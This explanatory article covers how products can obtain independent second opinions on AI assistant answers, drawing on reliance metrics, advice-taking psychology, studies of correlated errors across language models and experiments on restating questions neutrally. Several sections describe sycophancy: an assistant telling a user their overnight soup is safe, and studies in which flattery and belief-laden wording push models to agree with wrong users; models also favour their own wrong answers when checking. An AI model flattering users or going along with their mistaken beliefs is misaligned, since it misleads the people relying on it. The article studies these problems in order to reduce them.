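# Building independent second opinions into conversations with AI assistants

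## Why users adopt wrong answers, and what a second opinion is meant to do

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers questions and gives advice in conversation. People consult assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about work, health and money, and some act on wrong answers. One possible remedy is a second opinion, which is a judgement on the same question from another source that does not defer to the assistant's reply. Second opinions are an old idea in medicine and publishing but a newer one in chats with AI assistants, and much of the research on how people handle them comes from tasks simpler than conversation.

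Suppose a user has left a pot of chicken soup on the stove overnight and does not want to throw it away. They tell the assistant that they plan to boil it hard for ten minutes and ask whether that will make it safe. The assistant says it will, because boiling kills bacteria. Boiling does kill bacteria, but the answer is wrong because some bacteria that grow in food at room temperature leave toxins that survive boiling. US food-safety agencies advise discarding cooked food after two hours out of the fridge. The user hoped for a yes and got one with a sensible explanation, so they see no need to check further.

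The product could send only the user's question to a second model and show its reply, "throw it out", beside the assistant's answer. The user would then know that the two systems disagree, but not which one to believe. Alternatively, the second model could critique the assistant's answer, for example by pointing out that boiling does nothing about the toxins. That gives the user a reason to weigh, but the second model has read the assistant's answer and may go along with it. A link to a food-safety agency's page lets the user check the answer without trusting any model, provided that the user opens the link and reads the page.

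### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) describes how people accept AI recommendations that contain sizable mistakes and reject ones that are highly accurate. Over-reliance is measured as the share of wrong AI advice that people follow, and under-reliance as the share of right advice that they reject. Appropriate reliance is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. On a question with two possible answers, it equals the person's accuracy, because rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one.

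A tester can compute these shares from final answers alone, but they don't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind, because a person who agrees with the assistant may have already held that view. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore record each person's answer before the advice arrives and compute two more shares. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people whose first answer is wrong switch to the advice when it is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people whose first answer is right keep it when the advice is wrong.

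The table holds fifty invented decisions on yes-or-no questions like the one about the soup.

| User's own answer, before advice | Assistant's answer | User's final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 25 |
| wrong | right | right | 9 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 6 |
| right | wrong | right | 2 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 3 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 5 |

- Over-reliance: the assistant is wrong in 10 decisions and the user ends up with its answer in 8 of them, or 80%.
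- Under-reliance: the assistant is right in 40 decisions and the user rejects its answer in 6, or 15%.
- Appropriate reliance: 25 + 9 + 2 = 36 of 50 decisions, or 72%.
- RAIR: 9 of the 15 users who start wrong and get right advice switch to it, or 60%.
- RSR: 2 of the 5 users who start right and get wrong advice hold on, or 40%.

These users would have scored 60% alone, and the assistant scores 80%. The advice helped, but the users would have scored higher by copying every answer. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases where a person and an AI system together outperform both the person alone and the system alone, so the users' 72% with advice would not qualify. They also define over-reliance more narrowly, counting only the 3 decisions in which a user gave up a right answer for wrong advice. Usage varies across the field. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation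 Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three naming schemes, and switching from a wrong answer to right advice is "appropriate reliance" under one of them and "beneficial over-reliance" under another. A review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), still found limited consensus on how to measure these concepts.

When an assistant is usually right, a one-point rise in under-reliance lowers accuracy more than a one-point rise in over-reliance. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, accuracy on two-choice questions is 1 − (0.2 × over-reliance + 0.8 × under-reliance). The table's rates of 80% over-reliance and 15% under-reliance give 1 − (0.16 + 0.12) = 0.72. If a second opinion cuts over-reliance from 80% to 60%, accuracy rises by 4 points, but if the extra doubt also raises under-reliance from 15% to 20%, that gain disappears. With a more accurate assistant, an even smaller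 rise in under-reliance would cancel the same drop in over-reliance.

Real people can err by rejecting good advice as well as by accepting bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier on sixteen reviews chosen so that the advice was right on half. In the group that saw advice without explanations, RAIR was 30% and RSR 72%. These participants mostly stuck to their own view whether or not they should have, and their accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. However, they saw only the classifier's verdict, which is a poor substitute for an assistant that can explain itself and answer objections.

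### What a second adviser can add

The before-and-after procedure comes from the psychology of advice. In a judge-advisor system, a person (the judge) answers a question, receives advice from someone else (the advisor), and gives a final answer. Psychologists usually credit the design to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) used the procedure to ask thirty students fifteen questions about the dates of historical events, with a small bonus for accuracy. In the sample question, a judge who has guessed that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 learns that "advisor K" guessed 1830, and may then revise the answer.

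The canal opened in 1869. One guess is more than thirty years too late and the other more than thirty years too early, but their midpoint is within two years of the correct date. Yaniv explains why averaging helps by treating any estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and a random error. Averaging *n* estimates with independent random errors divides the variance of the random part by *n*, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the advisers share.

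Taking a majority vote on yes-or-no questions works much like averaging numerical estimates. If three models are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single model.

Disagreement is useful even without a vote. Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time will give the same answer on 68% of yes-or-no questions, and that shared answer will be right about 94% of the time. On the other 32%, the first answer will be right only half the time. A user needs to see both answers to tell these cases apart and know which questions deserve more work, although the second answer does not settle them. Lu and colleagues summarise research on human advisers as showing that conflict can improve decisions because it lowers the decision-maker's blind trust in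 any single adviser.

People get most of this benefit just by considering another opinion, even if they give it little weight. Yaniv measured the weight that each judge gave to advice as (final − initial) / (advice − initial), so that 0 means ignoring the advisor and 1 means adopting the advisor's figure. The average was 0.27. On the canal question, that weight would move a judge from 1905 to about 1885, well short of the midpoint. Mean error still fell from 56.2 years to 44.8, even though the advisors were fellow students who knew about as much as the judges did. Raising the weight to its best level would have reduced the error by only a few per cent more.

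The source of the advice mattered more. In a later study, Yaniv generated advice by shifting the judge's own estimate by a fixed number of years, towards the truth half of the time and away from it the other half. The judges still gave this advice some weight, but their mean error fell only from 65.6 years to 63.4. Advice derived this way from the judge's own answer carries no new information about the world.

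People also give less weight to advice that is far from their own opinion. The more knowledgeable judges in Yaniv's second study gave advice close to their own estimate a weight of 0.33 and distant advice 0.17. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky gave judges two, four or eight opinions at once and found that they discarded those far from their own view. Discarding outliers can improve accuracy when judges measure distance from the group's consensus, but judges who measure it from their own mistaken view discard the advice that would correct them. The user with the soup has a belief, an assistant that shares it and, at best, one dissenting opinion, and *The Benefit of Additional Opinions* (2004) reports that people tend to discount dissenters.

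### Assistants that were always wrong

Getting a date estimate from an anonymous student is quite different from talking with a fluent assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn to discount an assistant that keeps giving them bad advice. Participants answered thirty questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two choices, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

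The adviser was a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and the researchers told it which answer to defend. To establish its track record, they had it defend the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation and others did not. The percentages below are the shares of participants who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

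| Experiment and fifth question | Right answers shown? | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one the participant was unsure of | yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: one the participant was unsure of | no | 90% | 89% |
| 3: one the participant had right, with high confidence | yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: one the participant had right, with high confidence | no | 38% | 48% |

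Participants who got feedback relied less on the adviser that had misled them. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). In the third experiment, every participant began the last conversation with the right answer and was then given an argument for the wrong one, so the figures convert directly into RSR, which was 33% and 79% with feedback and 62% and 52% without.

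The participants behind the 67% figure had correctly learned that the adviser was reliable, and two thirds of them then gave up a right answer that they had held with about 95% confidence on average. People learn about an adviser's record from feedback, but that does not help them spot a good adviser's occasional bad answer, which is the more common problem for users of accurate assistants.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in assistants starts high and "is lost rather than gained". The high starting point is well supported. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and also recruited people as advisers, participants who disagreed with the adviser in the first conversation took the model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 50% of the time. It is less certain that trust isn't gained. After a perfect record, participants took the model's answer 90% of the time, and the small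 increase from 83% could be chance. But an exploratory comparison that held the mix of true and false answers constant found a rise from 74% to 90%.

Outside the laboratory, feedback of this kind is rare. As Jones and colleagues point out, people mostly ask assistants about things they do not already know, so they have trouble noticing errors. The results of financial, dietary or career advice arrive late. A failed job application has many possible causes, and some questions about history or relationships never get a settled answer. Outcomes can also mislead, as when the user eats the soup, feels fine and wrongly concludes that the advice was good. A second opinion cannot establish the correct answer, but it can reach users while they are deciding, when they seldom have any other way to find out whether the first answer was right.

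Designers also cannot count on users to notice wrong answers. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the model was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth than for a wrong answer against someone 90% confident, but only about 1 point more persuasive against someone 50% confident. People may also follow advice they say they distrust. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them followed it.

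In the third experiment, a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" persuaded 17% of participants, while a conversation persuaded 42%. A second opinion that gives only a short verdict may therefore be less persuasive than a first answer that comes with several paragraphs of argument, although the experiment did not test one against the other.

These percentages do not estimate how often people follow bad advice in daily life. The model was allowed to invent facts to defend an assigned answer, whereas an ordinary assistant errs unintentionally. Participants had no financial incentive to be accurate, and those in the first three experiments were undergraduates at one university. The contrast between feedback and no feedback is more reliable, since the third experiment assigned participants to the two conditions at random and reproduced the pattern of the first two.

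### When the error leans towards the user

In all of these experiments the adviser eventually contradicted the participant, whereas the assistant in the soup example told the user what they wanted to hear. The assistant's behaviour is an example of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when the user is wrong. Ordinary errors come from gaps in the system's knowledge, regardless of what the user believes, but sycophantic errors tend to match the user's existing belief. The assistant is therefore most likely to be wrong when the user is also wrong.

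In the invented table, the assistant makes five of its ten errors with users who started right and five with users who started wrong. A sycophantic assistant could have the same 80% accuracy but make all ten errors by agreeing with users who started wrong. The users' own knowledge, which stopped two errors in the table, would then stop none. RSR would have no cases to count, and a tester who looked only at the assistant's accuracy would see no change. Schemmer and colleagues deliberately leave cases where the assistant agrees with the user out of both RAIR and RSR, because nobody can tell whether a person who hears their own view repeated is relying on the AI system or on themselves. Over-reliance in the broader sense includes the cases where both are wrong, so it is the more useful count for sycophancy.

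People may also scrutinise an AI system's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, according to earlier work cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). Flattery may add to this effect. In the transcripts that Jones and colleagues analysed, it was the only tactic in the adviser's opening message that predicted whether the participant would come to agree with the adviser. The tactics were not randomly assigned, so the researchers could not establish that flattery was the cause.

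A second opinion may be the only disagreement a user in this position encounters, but that disagreement is easily lost. If the product forwards the whole conversation, the second model reads the same hopeful question about the soup and can also give the answer the user hopes for. The two models' errors then become correlated, meaning that they coincide more often than they would by chance.

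## Making the second opinion independent of the first

A second model may make the same errors as the first if it receives the forwarded conversation, if it is the same model in a new window, or if it runs the same web search and reads the same misleading page. A designer can remove any of these sources of shared error, but each change involves a tradeoff.

| What the two answers share | What the designer can change | What the change costs |
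|---|---|---|
| The model | Use a model from another company | User data goes to a second company, and the second model may be weaker |
| The conversation | Open a fresh context, meaning a new session without the earlier messages | Facts that the user supplied along the way |
| The first answer | Withhold it from the second model | The second model cannot point to the step that went wrong, and the two replies may be hard to compare |
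| The user's own view | Restate the question neutrally | Preferences that properly bear on the answer, and sometimes the user's exact meaning |
| The retrieved sources | Run a separate search | More time, and possibly worse pages |

A new session with the same model removes pressure from the earlier conversation but leaves the model's gaps in knowledge. Another company's model may fill some of those gaps, but it can still flatter users if the prompt reveals the answer they hope for.

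### How often different models make the same mistake

Switching models, the most obvious change, helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the models agreed on 42% of their shared errors, compared with 13% expected by chance.

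Models from the same company shared more errors, but on Helm this mattered less than accuracy. Being from the same company was associated with about 2 points more agreement on errors, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy was associated with more than 5. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they make are more alike, so a designer who pairs the two best models on the market should expect their errors to overlap a good deal.

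Most of the models in that comparison are now old, but measurements from 2026 look similar. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means independence and 1 means always erring together, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs about safety, which the models found much harder, the correlation was 0.60. When Hossain and colleagues added three of Google's Gemini models to the first test, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models, so using models from different companies did not make errors measurably more independent.

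*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a small benefit from getting the second opinion from a different model family. Among 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, errors on a mix of standard tests correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 within a family and 0.38 across families.

Correlations of this kind measure how often models fail on the same questions, but not how often they give the same wrong answer, which would mislead a user who sees two replies agree. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When both were wrong, GPT-4.1 and the Claude model chose the same option 50–71% of the time, against 27–38% expected from each model's habits, such as choosing option D less often. Each comparison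 rests on only 12 to 15 shared errors, and the result for the largest Claude model could be due to chance.

Models' mistakes can overlap even more in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Mistakes in a test's answer key can inflate the measured overlap, because every model that gives the true answer is then marked wrong. They are probably not the main cause, since *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that removing suspect questions from a set of numerical estimation questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

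That study also compared a second model with a second attempt by the same model. The errors in two estimates from one small model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for estimates from two different models. By a standard formula, *n* opinions whose errors have an average correlation ρ carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Thirty answers from the same model are therefore equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models to 1.65. Answers from two current models with a correlation of 0.42 are equivalent to about 1.4. Regenerating an answer adds almost no information. Asking a second model adds some, but asking a tenth adds little, although people may be impressed when ten models agree.

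Language models' errors are much more alike than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. The benefits that Yaniv measured may therefore be smaller when all the advisers are language models.

### What an agreed answer is worth

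Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on a third of those. Given the measurements above, less favourable numbers are more plausible, for example that both are wrong on 5% of questions and pick the same wrong option on 60% of those. At this accuracy, 5% corresponds to an error correlation of 0.44, close to what Hossain and colleagues found between companies, and 60% is the Helm average from Kim and colleagues.

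| Outcome, as a share of all questions | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 10% |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 0.7% | 2% |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 0.3% | 3% |

In the independent case, the models agree on 81.3% of questions, and their shared answer is wrong in 0.33 / 81.33 = 0.4% of those. The first model errs on 10% of all questions, and the second gives the same wrong answer on only 0.33% of all questions, so disagreement flags 97% of the first model's errors. In the correlated case, the models agree on 88% of questions, their shared answer is wrong in 3 / 88 = 3.4% of those, and disagreement flags 70% of the first model's errors.

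To use other numbers, let *e* be each model's error rate, *b* the share of questions both get wrong, and *s* the share of those on which they give the same answer. When the models agree, their answer is wrong with probability *bs* / (1 − 2*e* + *b* + *bs*). Disagreement flags a fraction 1 − *bs*/*e* of the first model's errors.

The second model is useful even when its errors are correlated with the first's. The first model's answers are wrong 10% of the time, but the answers both models agree on are wrong only 3.4% of the time, or about one in 29. A designer who assumed the errors were independent would expect about one in 240 of those agreed answers to be wrong. A label such as "confirmed by a second model" based on that assumption would greatly overstate the answer's reliability.

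In the correlated case, the models disagree on 12% of questions. The first model is right in 5 of every 12 disagreements, the second in another 5, and neither in the remaining 2, so a user who always switched to the second answer would be right no more often than one who always kept the first.

These are averages over all questions, and they come from multiple-choice tests, where no user is hoping for a particular reply. When a user's wording biases both models in the same direction, both may be wrong far more often than 5% of the time. Open conversation also has no fixed options to compare. "Boil it and it will be fine" and "reheating should make it safe" are the same answer in different words, so the product needs a reliable way to decide whether two replies agree.

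### Choosing the second model

A weaker model tends to make different mistakes from a stronger one, but its low accuracy limits the benefit. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of the leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small models that anyone can download. The small models were right just 66% of the time when choosing between two responses, where guessing would score 50%.

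Their figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose the first model is right 92% of the time. A small second model would disagree with about 55% of its errors, and another leading model with about 40%. But the small model would disagree on about 35% of all questions, and the first model would be right in seven out of eight of those cases. The other leading model would disagree on about 6.5% of questions, and the first model would be wrong in half of them. So the small model catches more errors but raises many more false alarms, and users who act on them will reject good answers.

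A better aim is a second model of similar accuracy that fails on different questions. Company names are a poor guide to finding one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared failures from the models' writing. They took open-ended responses from 38 models and measured how well a file-compression program shrank two models' responses together, which shows how much structure the texts share. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten separate tests. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance, on a scale with a maximum of 1, averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar. The association is modest, and it doesn't establish that choosing a model with a different style would reduce shared errors. A designer can measure shared failures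 directly by running candidate models on a few hundred questions from the product's own subject, with known answers, and counting *b* and *s*.

Research on checking answers also supports using a different model as the checker. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems from nine problem sets and judge solutions. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. If a model is right 70% of the time, and 80% of the solutions that a checker accepts are right, the gain is 10 points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own work, somewhat larger within a model family and largest across families. The gain across families was smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike, because the checker accepted more wrong ones. Training that improved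 the models' reasoning made them better at checking solutions from other families but worse at checking their own.

The gains were largest for mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking a solution can be easier than finding it. They were smaller for factual questions, because the checker needs to know much the same facts as the solver. The soup question is a factual one, and a model that does not know about heat-stable toxins will find nothing wrong with the advice to boil.

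Many comparisons between outside checking and self-checking change two things at once, because the outside checker is often more capable as well as different. In *PROVE* (2026), a study of answers to questions about medical images, checking by another model scored 0.821 and self-checking scored 0.726, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. But the outside checker was GPT-5.4, which scored 0.801 when checking its own answers, while the other models scored about 0.645 when checking theirs. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from using a stronger checker.

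*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested how six models judged answers to medical image questions when they weren't told who had written them. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was as a judge and how convincing its errors were. Hiding the author's name is therefore not enough to make a model judge its own work impartially.

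### A fresh context, and what it removes

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested both a new session and a new model on longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each, for 150 errors. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed the artifacts under ten conditions, three times each, in 900 sessions. One review by Claude in a new session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 42.7%. All four reviewers had the same prompt, which contained only the artifact.

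The 14-point gap (95% confidence interval about 7 to 22) does not show that using a different model was the cause, because GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the artifacts where a comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment also has weak records. Song is the sole author and kept no raw output from the same-model sessions. One self-review run was excluded after an audit found that most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, and the remaining same-model records are unverified. The main comparison uses the first of three runs, and Claude's reviews varied widely between runs, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. A program matched the findings to an answer key in Korean, but Claude wrote 20 of its 30 first-run reviews in English, so the program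 may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. When Song reanalysed public data from another benchmark, adding a different model made no detectable difference. The experiment's result is in the same direction as those of the larger verification studies, but its 14 points can't support a forecast.

Starting a new session did little on its own. Claude scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session where it had written the artifact, on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. That difference is well within chance. When asked to review again in the same conversation, Claude scored 21.7%, significantly worse than in the new session. An "are you sure?" button that puts the question back to the same assistant is therefore a doubtful safeguard. However, these comparisons rest on the unverified records, and none involved a user with a view to defend. A new session may matter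 more when the user has spent twenty messages arguing for a plan.

A product that can use only one model can still have that model check its own work. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a model can catch its own errors by comparing several attempts and investigating where they differ, concentrating on one claim at a time, or looking up evidence for a claim that the first attempt took for granted. Each of these methods gives the model something new to work with, unlike a plain request to try again.

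Withholding the earlier conversation from the second model also withholds facts. Suppose a user mentions early on that they take the blood thinner warfarin, and much later asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a headache. The assistant warns against it because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. A second model that receives only the last message may answer that ibuprofen is fine for most adults. The user then sees two systems disagree, with no sign that the second never received the information about warfarin. The product has to pass such facts to the second model without passing on the assistant's conclusions.

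Withholding the assistant's answer is simpler, because a second model can answer the question without it. A designer who also wants a critique can show the second model the assistant's answer after it has given its own.

### Taking the user's view out of the question

In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested how a user's wording affects sycophancy. They turned each of 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, into ten statements on the same subject. Some statements were plain and others began "I believe" or "I am convinced", and some denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all 440 questions and statements, and two models graded the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Replies to questions were almost free of sycophancy.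 Replies to plain statements were more sycophantic, those to "I believe" statements more so, and those to "I am convinced" statements the most.

The researchers then tried several remedies on the statements. The estimates below come from their statistical model and have no everyday unit, but lower values mean less sycophancy.

| Treatment of the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
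| None | 1.13 |
| An instruction to reply without being sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The answering model restates it as a question, then replies | 0.16 |
| A separate model restates it, and the answering model receives only the question | −0.55 |

The last treatment, which worked best, is easy to build into a second opinion because the product already has to write a new prompt. Only changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped a little, but less than the plain instruction did. *SWAY* (2026) also found the plain instruction unreliable, with moderate benefits and occasional backfires. Asking models to consider what they would answer under the opposite assumption brought sycophancy close to zero. A product could similarly send the second model two versions of a question that lean in opposite directions and check whether the answer flips, which would mean the wording is driving it.

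None of this shows that restating questions produces fewer wrong answers. Dubois and colleagues chose questions without a single correct answer, so they could measure the manner of the replies but not their accuracy. They used single messages written by a model, and the scores started low, with a median of 1 out of 15. They also warn that automatic rewriting can subtly change a user's meaning, particularly on medical and mental-health questions.

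The rewriter has to distinguish a user's beliefs from their preferences. The second model should assess a belief such as "I'm sure boiling will fix it" independently, but its advice has to take account of a preference such as "I would rather lose some income than move house" to answer the user's question. Personal disputes are harder, because the user's account of events is often both the only evidence and the thing in doubt.

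### Searching separately

Two models that read the same search results are exposed to the same errors and omissions, which can start with the wording of the query. A search for "boil soup left out overnight to make it safe" is likely to favour pages that discuss boiling as a remedy, while a search for "chicken soup left at room temperature overnight" may lead sooner to advice to throw the soup out. The second model should therefore write its own query from the restated question.

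The two searches can end on the same page. If a food-safety agency has the best page on the subject, both models should find it, and pushing the second model towards a different, poorer source would make its answer worse. The product should then count their agreement as support from one good source rather than two.

If the second opinion comes from a different model with older knowledge, it can contradict a correct, up-to-date answer. In Song's experiment, about 7% of the false alarms from outside reviewers appeared to be claims that some feature or tool did not exist, possibly because the reviewer's training data did not cover it. Giving the second model today's date and access to search should make this less likely.

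### Composing the second model's prompt

No study has tested the whole of the following procedure. It combines the findings on restatement with the precautions above.

1. **Find the decision.** Identify what the user is trying to decide, which may be broader than the last message. The soup user asks about boiling but needs to know whether to eat the soup.
2. **Collect the facts.** Go through the whole conversation and copy every fact from the user that could change the answer, such as ages, medicines, amounts, dates and places. Keep the user's uncertainty, so that "I think it was about six hours" does not become "six hours". Leave out facts that only the assistant supplied, since they may be part of its mistake.
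3. **Separate beliefs from preferences.** Keep the preferences and constraints that a good answer must respect. Remove the user's opinion of the right answer, signs of what they hope to hear, and everything the assistant concluded.
4. **Write a neutral question.** Have a separate model call do the rewriting, with an instruction not to answer. If the user has proposed a plan, include it as one possibility without saying who favours it.
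5. **Test the wording.** Ask another model to guess from the new prompt which answer the user wants. If it can usually tell, rewrite the prompt. Then check the list of facts again, because a rewriter that removes opinions can easily remove a relevant detail with them.
6. **Send it to the second model in a fresh context.** Turn off any memory of the user, allow a separate search, and ask for an answer, the main reason and any missing fact that would change the answer. The last item helps to expose disagreements that come from lost context.
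7. **Compare the answers afterwards.** Let the user see the restated question beside the second answer, so that they can correct it if the rewriting changed their meaning.

For the soup, the finished prompt could read:

> A pot of cooked chicken soup sat on the stove at room temperature overnight. Is it safe to eat? Would boiling it for ten minutes make a difference? Give your answer, your main reason, and any missing fact that would change the answer.

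## Showing a second answer, or several, beside the first

Once a product has an independent second answer, its designers have to decide when and how to show it. The simplest design puts it beside the first answer every time. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu and colleagues tested this design in two experiments, then ran a third in which people saw the second answer only if they asked for it. They preregistered all three, publishing their measures and planned analyses before collecting data.

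### A second opinion on every question

The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each judged whether the same 20 film reviews, 280 to 300 words long, were positive or negative. Every review appeared with an AI system's one-line verdict, which gave no reasons and was right for 15 of the 20. The researchers had built the system, a text classifier rather than a chatbot, by training a language model called RoBERTa on 5,000 other reviews. Participants earned $1.20, plus five cents for each correct decision if they got more than 65% right.

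In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 428 people to four groups. One group saw only the AI's verdicts. The other three also saw verdicts from "peers", workers who had judged the reviews earlier without seeing the AI's answers. The researchers chose a different set of peers for each of these three groups, so that the peers agreed with the AI on 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

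All three groups with second opinions followed the AI less than the group that saw only the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. The table shows these effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| How often the peers agreed with the AI | Fall in over-reliance (*d*) | Rise in under-reliance (*d*) |
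|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.22 |

With the 77% peers, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Accuracy did not change detectably in any group because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the smaller rise in under-reliance affected more decisions. But participants who saw the 30% peers were more confident in their correct decisions than those who saw no second opinion.

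The second experiment, with 516 new participants, tested whether the stated source of the second opinion mattered. A control group again saw only the AI's verdicts. Four other groups also saw verdicts from the 77% or the 30% peers, which the researchers attributed either to another worker or to another AI model trained with a different algorithm. Human workers had given all of these second opinions, so the experiment tested the effect of an AI label, not the advice a real second model would give.

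Under-reliance rose in all four groups with second opinions. Over-reliance fell significantly in every group except the one that saw the 77% peers labeled as AI. That group and the one that saw the 30% peers described as workers were also significantly less accurate than the control group. Across the four groups, the label had no detectable effect on any measure of reliance, so the poor result for the 77% peers labeled as AI may be due to chance. It is still a concern for designers, because that condition most resembles a product with two models of similar quality.

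The significance tests in both experiments treat every decision as a separate observation, which gives the first experiment 8,560 observations from 428 people. Each person's 20 decisions are likely to resemble each other, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest.

### Why the second opinions did not improve accuracy

To examine individual reviews, Lu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and between reviews. Their estimates for the first experiment, when converted to percentages, give the chance that a typical participant followed the AI on a typical review.

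| Second opinion on this review | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% |
| One of the 77% peers agreed with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| One of the 77% peers disagreed with the AI | 67% | 55% |
| One of the 30% peers agreed with the AI | 83% | 66% |
| One of the 30% peers disagreed with the AI | 73% | 49% |

When one of the 77% peers disagreed, participants became 20 points less likely to follow the AI when it was right and 24 points less likely to follow it when it was wrong. Disagreement made them doubt the AI but hardly helped them tell when it was wrong.

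Participants did not trust the AI more when the peer agreed with it. When the AI was wrong, those whose peer agreed with it were even less likely to follow it than those who saw no peer. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the amount of disagreement across the whole task as a rough guide to the AI's accuracy and adjusted their trust to match, without examining each case. The second experiment fits this explanation and complicates the idea that disagreement on a given review is what lowers reliance. When the 30% peers were labeled as AI, reliance on right answers fell from 85% to 55% when they agreed, but only to 70% when they disagreed.

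The second opinions were also poor. Lu and colleagues report how often each set of peers agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, so readers can work out how informative those opinions were.

| How often the peers agreed with the AI | How often the peers were right | AI accuracy when they agreed | AI accuracy when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 72% | 80% | 57% |
| 50% | 52% | 77% | 73% |
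| 30% | 42% | 78% | 74% |

The AI was right on 75% of reviews overall, so disagreement from the 50% or 30% peers was almost no evidence of whether it was right on a particular one. Participants could not have known this, and they trusted the AI less. Disagreement from the 77% peers was informative, but the AI was still right in most of those cases. The best response would have been to reread the review.

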